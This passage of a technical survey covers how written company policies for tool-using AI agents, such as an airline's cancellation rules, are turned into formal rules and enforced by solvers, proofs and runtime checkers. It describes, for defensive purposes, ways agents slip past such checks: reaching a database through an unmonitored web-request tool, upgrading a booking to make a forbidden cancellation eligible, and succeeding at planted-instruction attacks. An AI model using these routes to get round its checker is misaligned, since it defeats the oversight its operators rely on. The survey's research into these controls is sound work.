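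Only the overall structure is formal. The conditions, exceptions and requirements remain English sentences, so an engineer still has to turn them into checks. An optional step translates the rules into logic and uses an SMT solver to look for pairs in which one rule requires what the other forbids, but it can find only contradictions that the translation preserves.

The program extracted 522 rules from four documents and merged duplicates, leaving 427. A model judged 85.7% of the rules from the privacy regulations under HIPAA, the American health-data law, to be testable, but only 33.3% of those from the sampled articles of the EU's AI Act. The program's coverage of passages that human annotators had marked ranged from 0.55 for the AI Act to 0.76 for HIPAA. Average similarity between the contents of the extracted fields and the annotators' versions was only 0.24 to 0.30 on a scale from 0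 to 1. The program therefore seems better at finding passages that contain rules than at restating them as people would.

Merging duplicates can also combine duties that are distinct. Datla and colleagues describe two duties from one provision of the AI Act. One is to verify and document that other data would not be enough to detect bias, and the other is to state in the processing records why sensitive data was necessary. The program merged them, although a company could fulfil the first and forget the second. In their tests of the program's components, merging lowered coverage from 0.94 to 0.89 with the stronger of two models.

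*Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues at IBM, 2025) starts from an agent's tools instead. For each tool in τ-bench's airline domain, a language model collects the policy passages that restrict its use. The model then looks for passages it missed, splits compound rules and sets aside rules that a program could not check before the tool runs. The researchers compared the results with mappings they had made by hand for all 14 tools. Of the passages GPT-4o selected, 88% were correct, and it found 77% of those it should have found.

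They consider the second figure more important, because an expert can delete a wrong passage more easily than notice a missing one. Their review screen therefore highlights the parts of the policy that no rule refers to. Longer documents made the task harder. Adding unrelated retail policies after the airline policy lowered F1, a score that combines the two figures, from 0.80 to 0.65. Placing the retail policies first lowered it only to 0.71.

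### Drafting rules with critics

Mondl and colleagues automated the drafting of Cedar rules. They have a commercial interest in the method because their employer, Sondera, sells it. Their program first derives a Cedar schema from the definitions of the agent's tools. Gemini 3 Pro then writes rules from the agent's instructions, the tool definitions and the policy. A "hard critic" built on Cedar's own software rejects rules with invalid syntax or undeclared names, and flags rules that conflict or can never take effect. A "soft critic" uses two calls to the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash to check whether the rules match the policy's meaning. Gemini 3 Pro revises its draft in response to both critics.

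The hard critic reliably checks the rules' form and logic, but only a model compares the rules with the written policy. A Cedar rule set that permits cancellation for the wrong reasons can therefore pass the hard critic as valid and free of conflicts.

Mondl and colleagues tested their Cedar rules on recordings of a medical-records agent, using a policy that Hong and colleagues had generated. By the count of Mondl's team, Hong's team had written checks by hand for 23 of the policy's 88 rules. In 300 ordinary runs with those checks in place, Hong's team measured no violations, while the Cedar rules would have blocked 167 of the runs. Mondl's team concludes that the Cedar rules cover more of the policy.

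That conclusion is plausible, but the block rate doesn't establish it, because nobody labelled which of the 167 blocks were correct. The agent tried to write to a medical record in 86 of those 300 runs, and the Cedar rules blocked 85 of them. A single rule banning all writing would have blocked all 86. Across all the recordings, the two rules that fired most often, 416 times each, require the agent to restate the patient's identity and obtain confirmation before writing. The agent may have skipped those steps, in which case the blocks were correct. To find out, somebody would have to read a sample of the blocked runs and check that the rules let through a run in which the agent did everything properly.

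The comparison also includes rules taken from code rather than from the policy. Mondl and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 copy these constraints from Hong and colleagues' tools to make the two systems comparable. The source tags show which rules came from the policy and which from the code. One copied rule, on the priority of a service request, fired 280 times.

### Guard code and tests

After mapping passages to tools, Zwerdling and colleagues turn the passages into Python functions, called guards, which run just before the tool. They use test-driven development, so the tests are written first. For each rule, a model describes cases that comply with it and cases that violate it, and these become tests. Another model then writes the guard and revises it until the guard passes the tests and a type checker, or the model runs out of attempts.

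Passing those tests proves little, because they come from the same reading of the policy as the code. If the model took "within 24 hours" to mean within 24 hours of departure instead of booking, both the test and the guard would contain the mistake. The researchers therefore wrote 61 separate tests by hand for the six tools that change data. Guards from GPT-4.1 passed 82% of them on average when the mapping was also made by hand, and 75% when a model had produced it. The guards did worse on permitted cases than on forbidden ones, which the researchers attributed to invented code that stopped a guard from finishing.

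On 22 airline tasks in which the customer asks for something the policy forbids, an agent succeeded in 68.5% of attempts with the fully automatic guards and 45.0% without them. The estimated chance that ten attempts would all succeed rose from 22.7% to 50.0%. Every task contained a forbidden request, so these results don't measure how often the guards refuse legitimate requests.

The design could cause such refusals because the model splits rules into their smallest parts, especially where "or" joins the conditions. Each part becomes its own function, and a call goes ahead only if every function succeeds. Splitting rule 2 this way would turn its "or" into "and", unless each function repeated the alternatives. A reviewer should therefore read the functions for one tool together.

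### Translating a rule there and back

Amrollahi and colleagues look for translation errors without test cases or a correct answer written in advance. They translate a rule from English into logic, back into English, and into logic again. Each translation is a separate model call, so the later calls never see the original rule. An SMT solver then tries to find a situation in which the two logical versions give different answers. If none exists, the two versions are equivalent.

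When they differ, a model examines the steps in order and names the first one that changed the meaning. The program repairs that step, repeats the ones after it and checks again, up to three times. The researchers compared this with repairing a random step and with starting again from the original rule:

| Rules and translating model | No repair | Random step | Start again | Diagnosed step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
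| Traffic, Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.7% | 66.7% | 64.7% | 85.3% |
| Traffic, GPT-5.2 | 61.3% | 78.7% | 84.7% | 82.7% |
| Wildlife, Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.3% | 77.9% | 81.8% | 85.7% |
| Wildlife, GPT-5.2 | 67.1% | 77.6% | 85.5% | 78.9% |

The percentages are the shares of 150 traffic rules and 77 wildlife rules (76 for GPT-5.2) that ended with equivalent translations. Diagnosis helped Claude but not GPT-5.2, which attributed the error to the first step in 83% of traffic diagnoses and 97% of wildlife diagnoses. When Claude diagnosed the errors and GPT-5.2 did everything else, the shares rose to 90.7% for traffic rules and 94.7% for wildlife rules. Not every difference is robust. On wildlife rules, the small advantage of Claude's diagnosis over starting again disappeared in two further runs.

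If the two formal versions are equivalent, the last two translations preserved the meaning, but the first translation may still be wrong. Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge that if the first translation drops a condition, the English version will lack it too, and the second formal version will match the first. The faulty cancellation rule could pass this way. "Under 24 hours implies allowed" would become "bookings under 24 hours old may be cancelled" in English, which would then be translated back into the same implication.

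To see how often this happens, the researchers used a small language model to compare the original text with the English version. It classed about 16% of the rules with equivalent translations as unrelated to the original or contradicting it. After diagnosed repair, the rate was 1.4 to 2.5 times as high among rules that had failed the equivalence check. Because the model makes mistakes, particularly on legal text, one of the researchers judged 25 first translations without knowing the solver's verdict. There was a minor error in one of the 14 that had passed and in three of the 11 that had failed, and there were no serious errors. This small sample suggests that a translation that passes is probably accurate, and that a failure often comes from a later step.

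The rules that no method could repair can help human reviewers decide what to check. Some had nested combinations of "and" and "or", as the cancellation rule does. Some had exceptions that suspend a duty, and the program restated these exceptions as positive rules and then inverted them. Others had a numerical limit that depends on another fact, and the translation often omitted that dependence. The method also treats each rule separately, so it would miss an exception stated in another sentence, such as the one for cabin changes in basic economy.

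### Proving a checker against a specification

Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues (2026), in *interwhen*, use Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify mathematical proofs. A language model first writes a formal specification of each rule, then a program that checks the rule, and finally a proof that the two always agree. If the proof fails, the model can revise its work. For the cancellation rule, the specification and the statement to prove might look like this:

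```
def MayCancel (b : Booking) : Prop :=
  b.legsFlown = 0 ∧
    (b.hours < 24 ∨ b.airlineCancelled ∨
     b.business ∨ b.insuredReason)

theorem check_correct (b : Booking) :
  check b = true ↔ MayCancel b
```

The first part defines when the agent may cancel a booking, with `∧` for "and" and `∨` for "or". The theorem states that the program `check` accepts a booking if and only if the booking meets this definition. A proof of the theorem covers every possible booking, not just the eight in the test cases.

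A person then has to compare only the specification with the policy and doesn't need to read the checking program. For a rule this short, the program would hardly be longer than the specification, so the proof saves little work. It saves more when the program has to search a long trace or combine many records. The proof doesn't protect against a faulty specification. If the definition left out `b.business`, a checker that followed it would wrongly refuse business passengers, and Lean would still accept a proof that the checker meets the specification.

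Bhat and colleagues tested the method in the telecom domain of τ²-bench, using a version that gives the agent all the customer's information from the start. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 32.2% without checkers and 83.8% with the Lean checkers. With Python checkers that people had validated by hand, it scored 87.7%, only 3.9 percentage points higher than with the automatic method.

But the rules in the policy document account for only part of such gains. The score was 42.1% with Python checkers based on the policy alone. It rose to 71.1% when the researchers added rules based on recurring mistakes in a few recorded runs, and to 87.7% when a small model also worked out from each customer's request which tool calls the agent had to make.

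One of the added rules requires mobile data top-ups to be exactly 2GB, a limit taken from the benchmark's expected answers, although the written policy allows "at most 2GB". A reviewer comparing the formal rule with the text would have approved the looser limit, because it is a correct translation. The stricter rule raises the score, but only the company that wrote the policy could say which limit it meant.

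## Checking the rule set for errors before it is used

A reviewer can match every rule to its clause and still miss that two rules contradict each other. Static checks look for such errors in the rule set before any conversation takes place. Many of them use an SMT solver. The rule author describes a suspicious kind of booking as a constraint, and the solver either finds a booking that satisfies it or proves that none exists.

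### Five questions for a solver

In the table, `permits` is the condition under which some rule allows a cancellation, and `forbids` is the condition under which some rule bans it. `old` and `new` are the complete cancellation conditions before and after a change to the policy.

| Check | Constraint | What a solution is |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict | `permits AND forbids` | A booking on which two rules disagree |
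| Reachability | The conditions of one rule | A booking to which the rule applies |
| Redundancy | One permission, but no other permission | A booking that only this rule allows |
| Gap | `NOT permits AND NOT forbids` | A booking that no rule decides |
| Version | `new AND NOT old` | A booking that only the new version lets customers cancel |

A solution to the check for conflicts, gaps or version changes is an example of a possible problem. The reachability and redundancy checks indicate a problem when they have no solution, because the rule then never applies or never makes a difference, respectively.

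### One conflict in full

Suppose the airline's rules include "bookings under 24 hours old may be cancelled" and "no cancellation once a leg is flown". As implications, they are:

```
(=> (< hours 24) may_cancel)
(=> (> legs_flown 0) (not may_cancel))
```

Asking whether both implications can be true together does not reveal the conflict, because an unflown booking satisfies both. The useful question is whether one booking can meet both conditions:

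```
(declare-const hours Real)
(declare-const legs_flown Int)
(assert (>= hours 0))
(assert (>= legs_flown 0))

(define-fun permits () Bool (< hours 24))
(define-fun forbids () Bool (> legs_flown 0))

(assert (and permits forbids))
(check-sat)
(get-model)
```

The last two lines request a verdict and an example. The verdict is `sat`, which means that a solution exists, and the example might be:

```
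hours = 10.0
legs_flown = 1
```

This customer bought a ticket in the morning, flew the first leg at midday and wants to cancel the rest in the evening. The first rule makes `may_cancel` true and the second makes it false. The solver could have picked any other booking age under 24 hours. The two lines with `>=` exclude impossible bookings, such as one made three hours from now. A larger vocabulary needs more of these background facts, for instance that nobody can fly more legs than the booking contains.

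The airline's original text avoids this conflict. Its list of grounds for cancelling follows the clause on flown legs and begins with "Otherwise", so it applies only to bookings with no flown legs. The conflict appears when somebody splits the passage into separate rules and omits that word.

One repair is to give the prohibition priority:

```
(define-fun may_cancel () Bool
  (and permits (not forbids)))
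```

For the 10-hour-old booking, `permits` and `forbids` are both true, so `may_cancel` is false. The two rules still overlap, but the result is now defined. The other repair writes an exception into the permission:

```
(define-fun permits () Bool
  (and (< hours 24) (= legs_flown 0)))
```

The conflict query now requires the number of flown legs to be both zero and more than zero, so the result changes to `unsat`.

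Both repairs allow the same cancellations, but exceptions take more work when the airline adds rules. If it adds business class as a ground, the priority automatically covers it. With exceptions, the author has to repeat the condition in the new rule, and the conflict check will find the omission if the author forgets.

However, a priority also settles conflicts that nobody has considered. Suppose a passenger has flown out and the airline then cancels the return flight. Rule 2 permits the agent to cancel the booking and rule 3 forbids it, so under deny-overrides the agent refuses, although the airline may well want to refund the unused leg. The conflict check is therefore worth running even in a language like Cedar, where prohibitions always override permissions. *AUTOCEDAR* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) sends conflicts between requirements back to a reviewer instead of letting Cedar's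 priority settle them silently.

### Dead rules, gaps and new versions

AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* presents an open-source tool that runs several of these checks on Cedar rules. The tool reports permissions with contradictory conditions and permissions that a prohibition always overrides. For example, a rule letting business passengers cancel after their outward leg would have no effect because rule 3 denies every such request. The tool also reports any kind of request that the rule set always refuses, which can happen when someone adds an overly broad prohibition.

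A permission is redundant if another one already allows everything it does. For example, a rule for "business bookings under 24 hours old" adds nothing to rule 2. Such a rule does no harm by itself, but it may mean that the other rule is broader than its author intended. A redundancy check could also have found the two equivalent compensation rules in Kang and colleagues' list, if the vocabulary declared every membership level and cabin.

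If the rule set contains only the two rules from the worked conflict, it has a gap, because neither covers an unflown booking made 30 hours ago. Cedar refuses the cancellation by default, while Winston and colleagues' checker would allow it. AWS's tool doesn't check separately for gaps, which makes sense given Cedar's default. The airline may still want a list of gaps, because the agent has no clause to cite to the customer when a refusal comes from the default.

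A version check can find that the new rules are equivalent to the old ones, more permissive, less permissive, or incomparable, meaning each version allows something the other refuses. If the airline raises the limit from 24 to 48 hours, the new version is more permissive, and the solver can return an example that only the new version allows, such as an unflown economy booking made 30 hours ago. If the airline also drops the business-class ground, the versions are incomparable.

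This check is particularly useful for edits that aren't supposed to change what the rules allow. In AWS's example, a photo-sharing application has one rule that lets owners view and comment on their photos and everyone do the same with public image files. Splitting it into three simpler rules turned the privacy condition into a separate prohibition. The tool reported that the new version was less permissive, because the prohibition blocked owners from their own private photos. Moving the condition into an `unless` clause on the permission for public files made the two versions equivalent.

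### Rules that block their own remedy

A rule can be free of conflicts and still make every conversation fail. Yu and colleagues had a language model translate a retail clause that requires the agent to authenticate the customer at the beginning of the conversation. The resulting rule blocked all tools, including the two lookup tools that perform the authentication, until the customer was authenticated. A solver that examines one call at a time would miss this fault, because the rule allows every call once the customer is authenticated. To detect it, a check needs information about which tools can satisfy the authentication condition.

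*NOMOS*, their October 2026 system, finds such faults without a solver. It compiles a policy in four passes:

1. Code splits the document into clauses.
2. A language model goes through the clauses five times and proposes rules that block a tool under some condition, which it must choose from a fixed list.
3. Code checks each proposed rule and discards those that too few of the five readings produced.
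4. Code writes out the remaining rules with their source clauses, along with a report of every repair and rejection.

The checks in the third pass compare each rule with the tool definitions and two tables that a person prepares. One table lists the tools that can lift each condition, and the other lists the arguments that each condition reads. The checks found these defects in the proposed rules for τ²-bench:

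| Defect | Airline (79 proposed) | Retail (53 proposed) | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule blocks a tool that would satisfy it | 0 | 4 | Unblock that tool |
| The rule requires confirmation for tools that only read data | 5 | 0 | Limit it to tools that change data |
| The condition reads an argument that the tool does not have | 8 | 1 | Drop the tool, and the rule if no tool is left |
| No tool in the domain can ever satisfy the rule | 5 | 0 | Reject |
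| The rule covers every tool and the program cannot narrow it | 11 | 2 | Reject |
| Total | 29 (37%) | 7 (13%) | |

After the majority vote and the merging of duplicates, ten airline rules and five retail rules remained. The percentages are based on proposals from five readings of the same document, so one repeated mistake can count five times. Yu and colleagues counted finished rules in another test, which used a separate set of proposals. With all the checks and the vote switched off, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not function. With the checks and the vote switched on, no such rules remained, although the test covered much the same defects as the checks. A larger commercial model made some of the same mistakes. One of its rules required authentication before the use of any of the 14 airline tools, although no tool in that domain performs authentication.

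The check for self-blocking rules examines each rule separately, so it misses deadlocks between rules. Suppose one rule blocks the booking lookup until the agent has verified the customer, and another blocks verification until the agent has looked up the booking. Each rule passes the check, but together they stop the conversation. Yu and colleagues built a two-rule file with this kind of deadlock, and their system loaded it without reporting a problem.

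A rule can also be well formed but mean the opposite of the policy clause it came from. A telecom policy told the agent to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The compiler turned this into a ban on sending payment requests while a bill was overdue, and the rule passed every static check. Yu and colleagues caught it by replaying the rules over recorded conversations in which the agent ran without any checks. The rule would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful runs. But the replay flags a rule only if it refuses at least 90% of the calls to a tool in successful runs, and it did not flag the basic economy rule that wrongly blocks cabin changes.

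With the compiled rules in place, the share of database changes that violated the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% on airline tasks and from 30.8% to 6.9% on retail tasks. The airline agent made only a third as many changes but solved tasks more consistently, with pass^4 rising from 21.2% to 34.4%. Retail success did not change significantly. Yu and colleagues counted violations with separate hand-written rules for 16 airline clauses and 11 retail clauses, so the figures leave out breaches of any other clause. Of the 40 remaining retail violations, 21 fell under two clauses for which the compiler had produced no rule, an omission that cannot be detected by checking only the finished rules.

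These results do not separate the effect of the static checks from the effect of enforcing any rules. A test with an office-messaging assistant comes closer to doing so. Some of its rules read a "recipient" argument that the tools did not have, so they never blocked anything. A static check found these rules and substituted a broader condition, which blocks a call if the user has not named its target. Successful attacks through planted instructions fell from 15 in 105 trials to none. But the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed also fell, from 57.1% to 14.3%, because the repaired rules blocked much of its normal work, which involves channels and links that it finds by reading messages.

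### Comparing two descriptions of one manual

In *MANTRA*, Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026) look for translation errors by having a language model formalise the same part of a manual twice. The language model writes a world model, which states what must be true before each tool call and what changes after it. It separately writes a list of checks for one test task, such as which calls the agent must make, which it must not make and their order. An SMT solver then searches for tool-call sequences on which the two disagree. The researchers aim to produce reliable test tasks for agents, but the comparison would work for any policy that can be written in both forms.

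The obvious query looks for a trace that passes the checks but breaks the world model:

`checks AND NOT world_model`

This query is too coarse. The world model is a long list of constraints joined by "and", so its negation is true if any one of them fails at any step. The solver could, for example, return a trace in which an unrelated fact changes for no reason. Such a trace does not help anyone find a mistake in the checks.

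The refined query keeps most of the world model in force:

`checks AND start AND other_tools AND effects AND NOT preconditions`

Here `start` specifies the facts at the beginning of the task, and `other_tools` contains every constraint on the tools that do not appear in the checks. For the tools that do appear, `effects` defines what each call changes and `preconditions` defines what must be true before the call. The only remaining way to satisfy the query is to call one of these tools too early or in the wrong circumstances.

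One of the test manuals covers requests for office hardware. The checks required the agent to look up the inventory and assign a warehouse worker, but did not specify the order. The world model required the inventory lookup first. The solver returned a two-call trace that passed the checks even though the agent assigned the worker before looking up the inventory. The program repaired the checks by adding the order, and the trace no longer passed.

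A second query looks for checks that are too strict. For each check, the solver searches for a trace that satisfies the world model and all the other checks but fails that one. Either query can show that the world model and the checks disagree, but not which is wrong. A language model then decides which to repair, and any cases still unresolved after five rounds go to a person.

This method can reveal an omission in either description, unlike the round trip of Amrollahi and colleagues, in which a condition lost in the first translation is also missing from the later ones. It still misses a mistake that appears in both descriptions, which is a real possibility because GPT-5.4 wrote both. Anand and colleagues inspected every task that passed and found no such mistake. They kept 285 of the 703 generated tasks, including 57 of 80 for the airline policy but only 43 of 164 for a cabin-safety manual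 of over 16,000 words.

The solver considers only traces of up to 16 tool calls. Anand and colleagues chose this limit because most of their tasks need few steps and longer traces take much more time to solve. If a manual allows at most 20 flight searches per conversation and one of the descriptions omits that rule, the solver would report no disagreement, because 16 calls are too few to break it. The result also holds only for the starting facts of the task. By contrast, the conflict check on rules 2 and 3 covers bookings of every age, because it examines a single decision. For longer sequences, *Soteria* instead verifies an agent's whole plan before the agent carries it out.

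### Writing rules to fit a fixed target

Vatsa and colleagues use a solver while a language model is still writing the rules. Their system, AutoCedar, first builds a target that the finished Cedar policy must meet. The target consists of floors, which are sets of requests that the policy must allow, and ceilings, which limit what it may allow. For rules 2 and 3 of the airline policy, two of the floors and the ceiling would be:

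```
floor 1:  hours < 24 AND legs_flown = 0
floor 2:  business AND legs_flown = 0
ceiling:  floor 1 OR floor 2 OR the floors for
          the other two grounds
```

A reviewer, either a person or a language model, approves small pieces such as `hours < 24`, each shown next to its source sentence, and decides which pieces belong together. The program then computes the floors and ceilings, so the reviewer never has to judge those formulas. The ceiling equals the combined floors only if the written list of grounds is complete. If the text doesn't make clear whether it is complete, the system asks the reviewer. This question should catch the missing "only" that left Winston and colleagues' rules underconstrained.

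The language model then drafts a policy, and the solver compares it with the target. If the draft left out rule 3, the solver could return the 10-hour-old booking with one flown leg. The program would pass this booking to the model and instruct it to tighten the policy. If the draft refused a booking inside a floor, the program would instruct the model to loosen the policy. The model can try up to 20 times, but it cannot change the target.

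Vatsa and colleagues tested this loop on 221 tasks that came with a target, and AutoCedar found a passing policy for all of them. In a subset of 100 tasks, the solver's plain messages were enough for 94, and the other six needed the instructions to tighten or loosen. A harder test used 200 written requirements, each with a correct policy that AutoCedar never saw. AutoCedar's policy allowed exactly the same requests as the correct one in 178 cases, compared with 132 when the same model wrote the policy directly.

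Three of the 200 runs did not finish. In the other 19 failures, the policy passed every check against its target, but the target was wrong, usually because a floor included requests that the correct policy denies. The quality of the target probably also explains most of the improvement over writing the policy directly, since joining the floors together already produces a policy that meets any target the system computes. Much therefore depends on the person who reviews the target. Vatsa and colleagues ran a study with 14 people, but the participants compared excerpts from finished policies and did not review targets.

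### Norms that nobody wrote down

All of these methods compare formal statements with other formal statements, so none of them can detect that the vocabulary lacks a distinction the policy needs. In an example from Vatsa and colleagues, a musician lets her band members download her new album. If the vocabulary gives each user a role called "band member" without recording which band, members of any band can download it. The airline would have the same problem if its vocabulary recorded who is a passenger but not which booking is theirs.

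The checks also don't detect actions that the written policy should forbid but doesn't. For example, when an agent upgrades an unflown economy booking in order to cancel it, the solver finds no conflict or gap, because rule 2 permits the cancellation and rule 3 does not apply.

*ToolGuardian* (2026), which uses logical rules to vet agents' tools, similarly notes that its rules always give the same answer for the same facts, but that a missing exception can make that answer wrong and passing tests does not prove the rules complete. For future work, it recommends mutation tests, which deliberately alter a rule to check whether any test case then fails, and scenarios written by independent authors. Only the scenarios could reveal the upgrade problem, because a mutation test can alter only existing rules.

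## Applying the rules during a conversation

Once the rule set has passed its static checks, the airline can connect it to the running agent through a checker that sits between the model and the tools. The checker tests each tool call the model proposes and passes on only those the rules allow.

### One cancellation request from start to finish

A customer who has proved her identity asks to cancel an insured economy booking because she is ill. She made the booking 30 hours ago. The agent looks it up and immediately proposes `cancel(b)`.

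The checker intercepts the call and gathers the facts that the rules need, using a model only for the customer's reason and her agreement.

| Fact | First attempt | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| `identity_verified` | True | True |
| `hours_since_booking` | 30 | 30.1 |
| `airline_cancelled` | False | False |
| `cabin` | Economy | Economy |
| `insured` | True | True |
| `stated_reason` | Health | Health |
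| `legs_flown` | 0 | 0 |
| `details_listed` | False | True |
| `confirmed` | False | True |
| Verdict | Deny | Allow |

Rule 2 permits the first attempt because the insurance covers illness, and rule 3 does not apply because she has not flown. But the agent has neither listed the details nor asked her to confirm, so rule 4 fails and the checker blocks the call, leaving the database unchanged.

Instead of a tool result, the agent receives an explanation, such as "Blocked under clause 4. List the details of this cancellation and ask the customer for an explicit yes." The agent does so, the customer agrees, and the agent proposes the same call again. The checker gathers every fact again, since a flight may have departed in the meantime. All the rules now allow the call, so the checker passes it to the tool and records the result.

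If the customer had given a change of plans as her reason, no second attempt could succeed. The explanation should then include an instruction to refuse, because otherwise the agent may keep trying. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) describes an airline task on which the agent repeatedly ran into the same check and failed all five trials.

Winston and colleagues take the explanation directly from the solver. It returns a minimal unsatisfiable core, a small set of constraints that cannot all be true. For an ineligible booking, the core would contain the cancellation rule and the facts that rule out each ground. The agent may revise its plan up to three times before control returns to the customer.

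Such an explanation can reveal too much. Listing "the cabin is economy" among the reasons points the agent towards the upgrade that made a booking eligible in the *Soteria* case. When a clause offers no legitimate remedy, it is safer to return only the clause number and an instruction to refuse.

The airline also has to decide what happens if a check crashes. Reddy and colleagues let the call go ahead, so that a programming error does not block legitimate customers. But a crash in the cancellation check could then let an agent cancel a flown booking. For actions that are hard to reverse, it is better to block the call and transfer the customer to a person.

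### Two conditions for a guarantee

Palumbo and colleagues can guarantee that no forbidden action runs, but only if two conditions hold. The first, which they call faithful observation, is that the facts are accurate. The second, complete mediation, is that every relevant action passes through the checker before it takes effect.

Mediation is incomplete if the agent can reach the database another way. Even if the airline checks every call to the cancellation tool, an agent with a general tool for web requests might cancel a booking directly through the airline's API. The FORGE system therefore also intercepts requests made through two common Python libraries, but it does not cover data sent through raw network sockets. FORGE can also add the required credentials to a request after approving it. If the agent never holds those credentials, a request that bypasses the checker will fail.

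Observation is unfaithful if a model misreads the customer's words or the checker works from an incomplete or outdated record. FORGE waits until its record includes every earlier event that may have influenced the proposed action, but it can still miss events when one piece of agent code starts several tasks in parallel. A flight could also depart between the check and the cancellation, so the cancellation tool should check again for flown legs as it updates the database.

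The guarantee covers only the formal rules. The airline policy allows one tool call at a time, but the Datalog version that Palumbo and colleagues tested omits this rule. Even with FORGE running, their airline agents made more than one call in 34.0% of the turns in which they called tools. The guarantee also does not ensure that customers get the help they are entitled to.

### Success rates with and without checks

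Three groups report how often agents completed τ²-bench's airline tasks with and without runtime checks:

| Experiment | Agent | Tasks × trials | Without checks | With checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palumbo and colleagues | Average of three models | 50 × 4 per model | 74.7% | 81.5% |
| Hong and colleagues | GPT-4o | 50 × 1 | 36% | 48% |
| Hong and colleagues | GPT-5 | 50 × 1 | 68% | 70% |
| Reddy and colleagues | GPT-4o mini | 50 × 5 | 29.6% | 42.0% |
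| Reddy and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | 50 × 5 | 61.2% | 71.6% |

Results can't be compared across rows because the groups used different versions of the tasks and different simulated customers. In each row, the agent's prompt contained the written policy whether or not the checks were used.

Palumbo and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on the airline tasks and on 114 retail tasks, with 1,968 trials using FORGE and 1,968 without it. Average retail success rose only from 86.3% to 87.4%. On airline tasks, pass^4 rose from 58.0% to 67.3%.

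On the airline tasks, GPT-5.2 gained 14.5 percentage points and Claude gained 7.5, but Gemini fell from 82.5% to 81.0%, and its pass^4 fell from 76% to 68%. FORGE's blocks are unlikely to have caused this decline, because they affected only two of Gemini's 50 tasks, and its success on those two rose. The losses came from the other 48 tasks, where FORGE allowed every call, so they were probably due to chance. Chance also seems to have helped GPT-5.2, whose pass^4 rose by 12.9 points on the tasks where FORGE blocked nothing.

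The average gain came almost entirely from tasks where the checker intervened. Across the three models, FORGE blocked at least one call in 33 of the 150 combinations of model and airline task. The success rate on those 33 rose from 38.6% to 69.7%. On the other 117, it was 84.8% with and without FORGE.

Reddy and colleagues found a similar pattern with four short Python checks, which covered eligibility for cancellation, baggage allowances, changes to the number of passengers, and whether the agent had read a record before changing it. On the 26 tasks where a check blocked a call, GPT-4o mini's success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24, it rose from 46.7% to 51.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4o mini's overall gain appeared again in 15 further trials per task. The researchers did not repeat the GPT-5.2 experiment, whose 95% confidence interval runs from 0.4 to 20.8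 points.

Blocking an agent's wrong changes helps it succeed, because the check returns an error that the agent can respond to. In 78% of GPT-4o mini's failures, the final database was wrong although no tool had reported an error. In one task, the customer gives false information to obtain a cancellation that the policy forbids. Agents with the checks solved it in 16 of 16 attempts, while those without solved it at most once in 16, because the check relies on the booking record and not on what the customer says.

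Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that part of the improvement may come from the explanation rather than the block. An agent that receives the relevant rule when it needs it might do better even if it could ignore the rule. They also wrote their checks from the airline policy and tested them on tasks built around the same policy, so the gain could be smaller on new requests.

Hong and colleagues tested checks in three domains. GPT-5's success rate rose from 59% to 72% on 100 tasks for an in-car assistant and from 59% to 67% on 300 medical-records tasks, and both gains were statistically significant. The two gains in the airline domain were not. The medical comparison used the same tools with and without checks. GPT-5 scored 64% with the benchmark's original, more general tools, and the improvement over that score was not significant.

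Without checks, GPT-5 violated at least one enforceable requirement in 21% of the in-car tasks and 23% of the medical ones. The medical figure rose to 62% on 50 tasks in which a simulated user tried to provoke a violation. Hong and colleagues list zero violations for agents with the checks, but this follows from the design and is not a measurement, because they counted violations with the same checks that block them.

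Winston and colleagues' results show the trade-off more clearly. They ran the 50 airline tasks four times each, with GPT-4.1 as both agent and customer. Their solver-based checker reduced the share of database-changing calls that were invalid from about half to 29%, but the agent also made fewer correct ones. They do not report how many of the missing correct calls were blocked by the checker and how many the agent never attempted. Overall success was slightly higher and more consistent with the checker, falling by 26% from pass^1 to pass^4, compared with 40% without it.

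The checks take little time. With 32 agents running at once, FORGE's median decision took 0.19 milliseconds on the server. The average airline trial lasted 67.1 seconds without FORGE and 70.7 with it, and model costs rose from 25.7 to 26.6 cents.

### Using a language model as the checker

Kang and colleagues object to checkers that read only the arguments of a proposed call, because they cannot enforce rules about the conversation. Suppose two customers have identical bookings, and the agent proposes to cancel both after one customer says yes and the other says no. The calls look the same, so a check limited to their arguments must be wrong about one of them.

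The PolicyGuard system uses a second language model to check each tool call that would change the database. This model receives the conversation, the written policy and a checklist for the tool, which another model generated from the policy in advance. It marks each item on the checklist as met or not met, then allows the call or blocks it with a message specific to the conversation, such as "The customer has not yet answered your question about insurance." The system does not check lookups.

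Kang and colleagues tested PolicyGuard on the 50 airline tasks, using the same model as agent and checker. Pass^4 rose from 46% to 58% with GPT-5.4, from 72% to 78% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 48% to 60% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Together, the results for the three models support a real effect, though several of the individual gains could be due to chance.

Almost all the improvement came from the 24 tasks where the correct outcome is a refusal. With PolicyGuard, every model passed all 24 in all four trials. On the other 26 tasks, which require a legitimate change, the number passed in all four trials stayed at five for GPT-5.4 and six for Gemini, and rose from 13 to 15 for Claude.

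The researchers also tested the Python guards of Zwerdling and colleagues, which have no access to the conversation. The guards raised GPT-5.4's pass^4 to 52% but lowered Claude's from 72% to 58%. Claude reliably completed five of the 26 legitimate changes with the guards, compared with 13 without them. A version of PolicyGuard whose checker received the policy but not the conversation completed none of its 104 attempts at legitimate changes.

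This is good evidence that a checker needs facts from the dialogue, but a formal checker can use those facts too. Kang and colleagues classify Winston and colleagues' system as limited to the call's arguments, although it also extracts facts from the conversation. They also criticise an earlier version of FORGE because it searched messages for keywords, which a customer can defeat by rephrasing. That weakness is in how the system obtained its facts, so a better classifier or a confirmation button could fix it without changing the rules.

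PolicyGuard doesn't require translating the policy into formal rules, but it cannot guarantee that a call follows the policy, because the model that checks the call can misread the policy or the conversation just as the agent can. For the airline, it makes more sense to use a model only to determine whether the customer agreed and what reason they gave, and then apply the formal rules to those answers and the booking record.

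### Verifying a plan before acting

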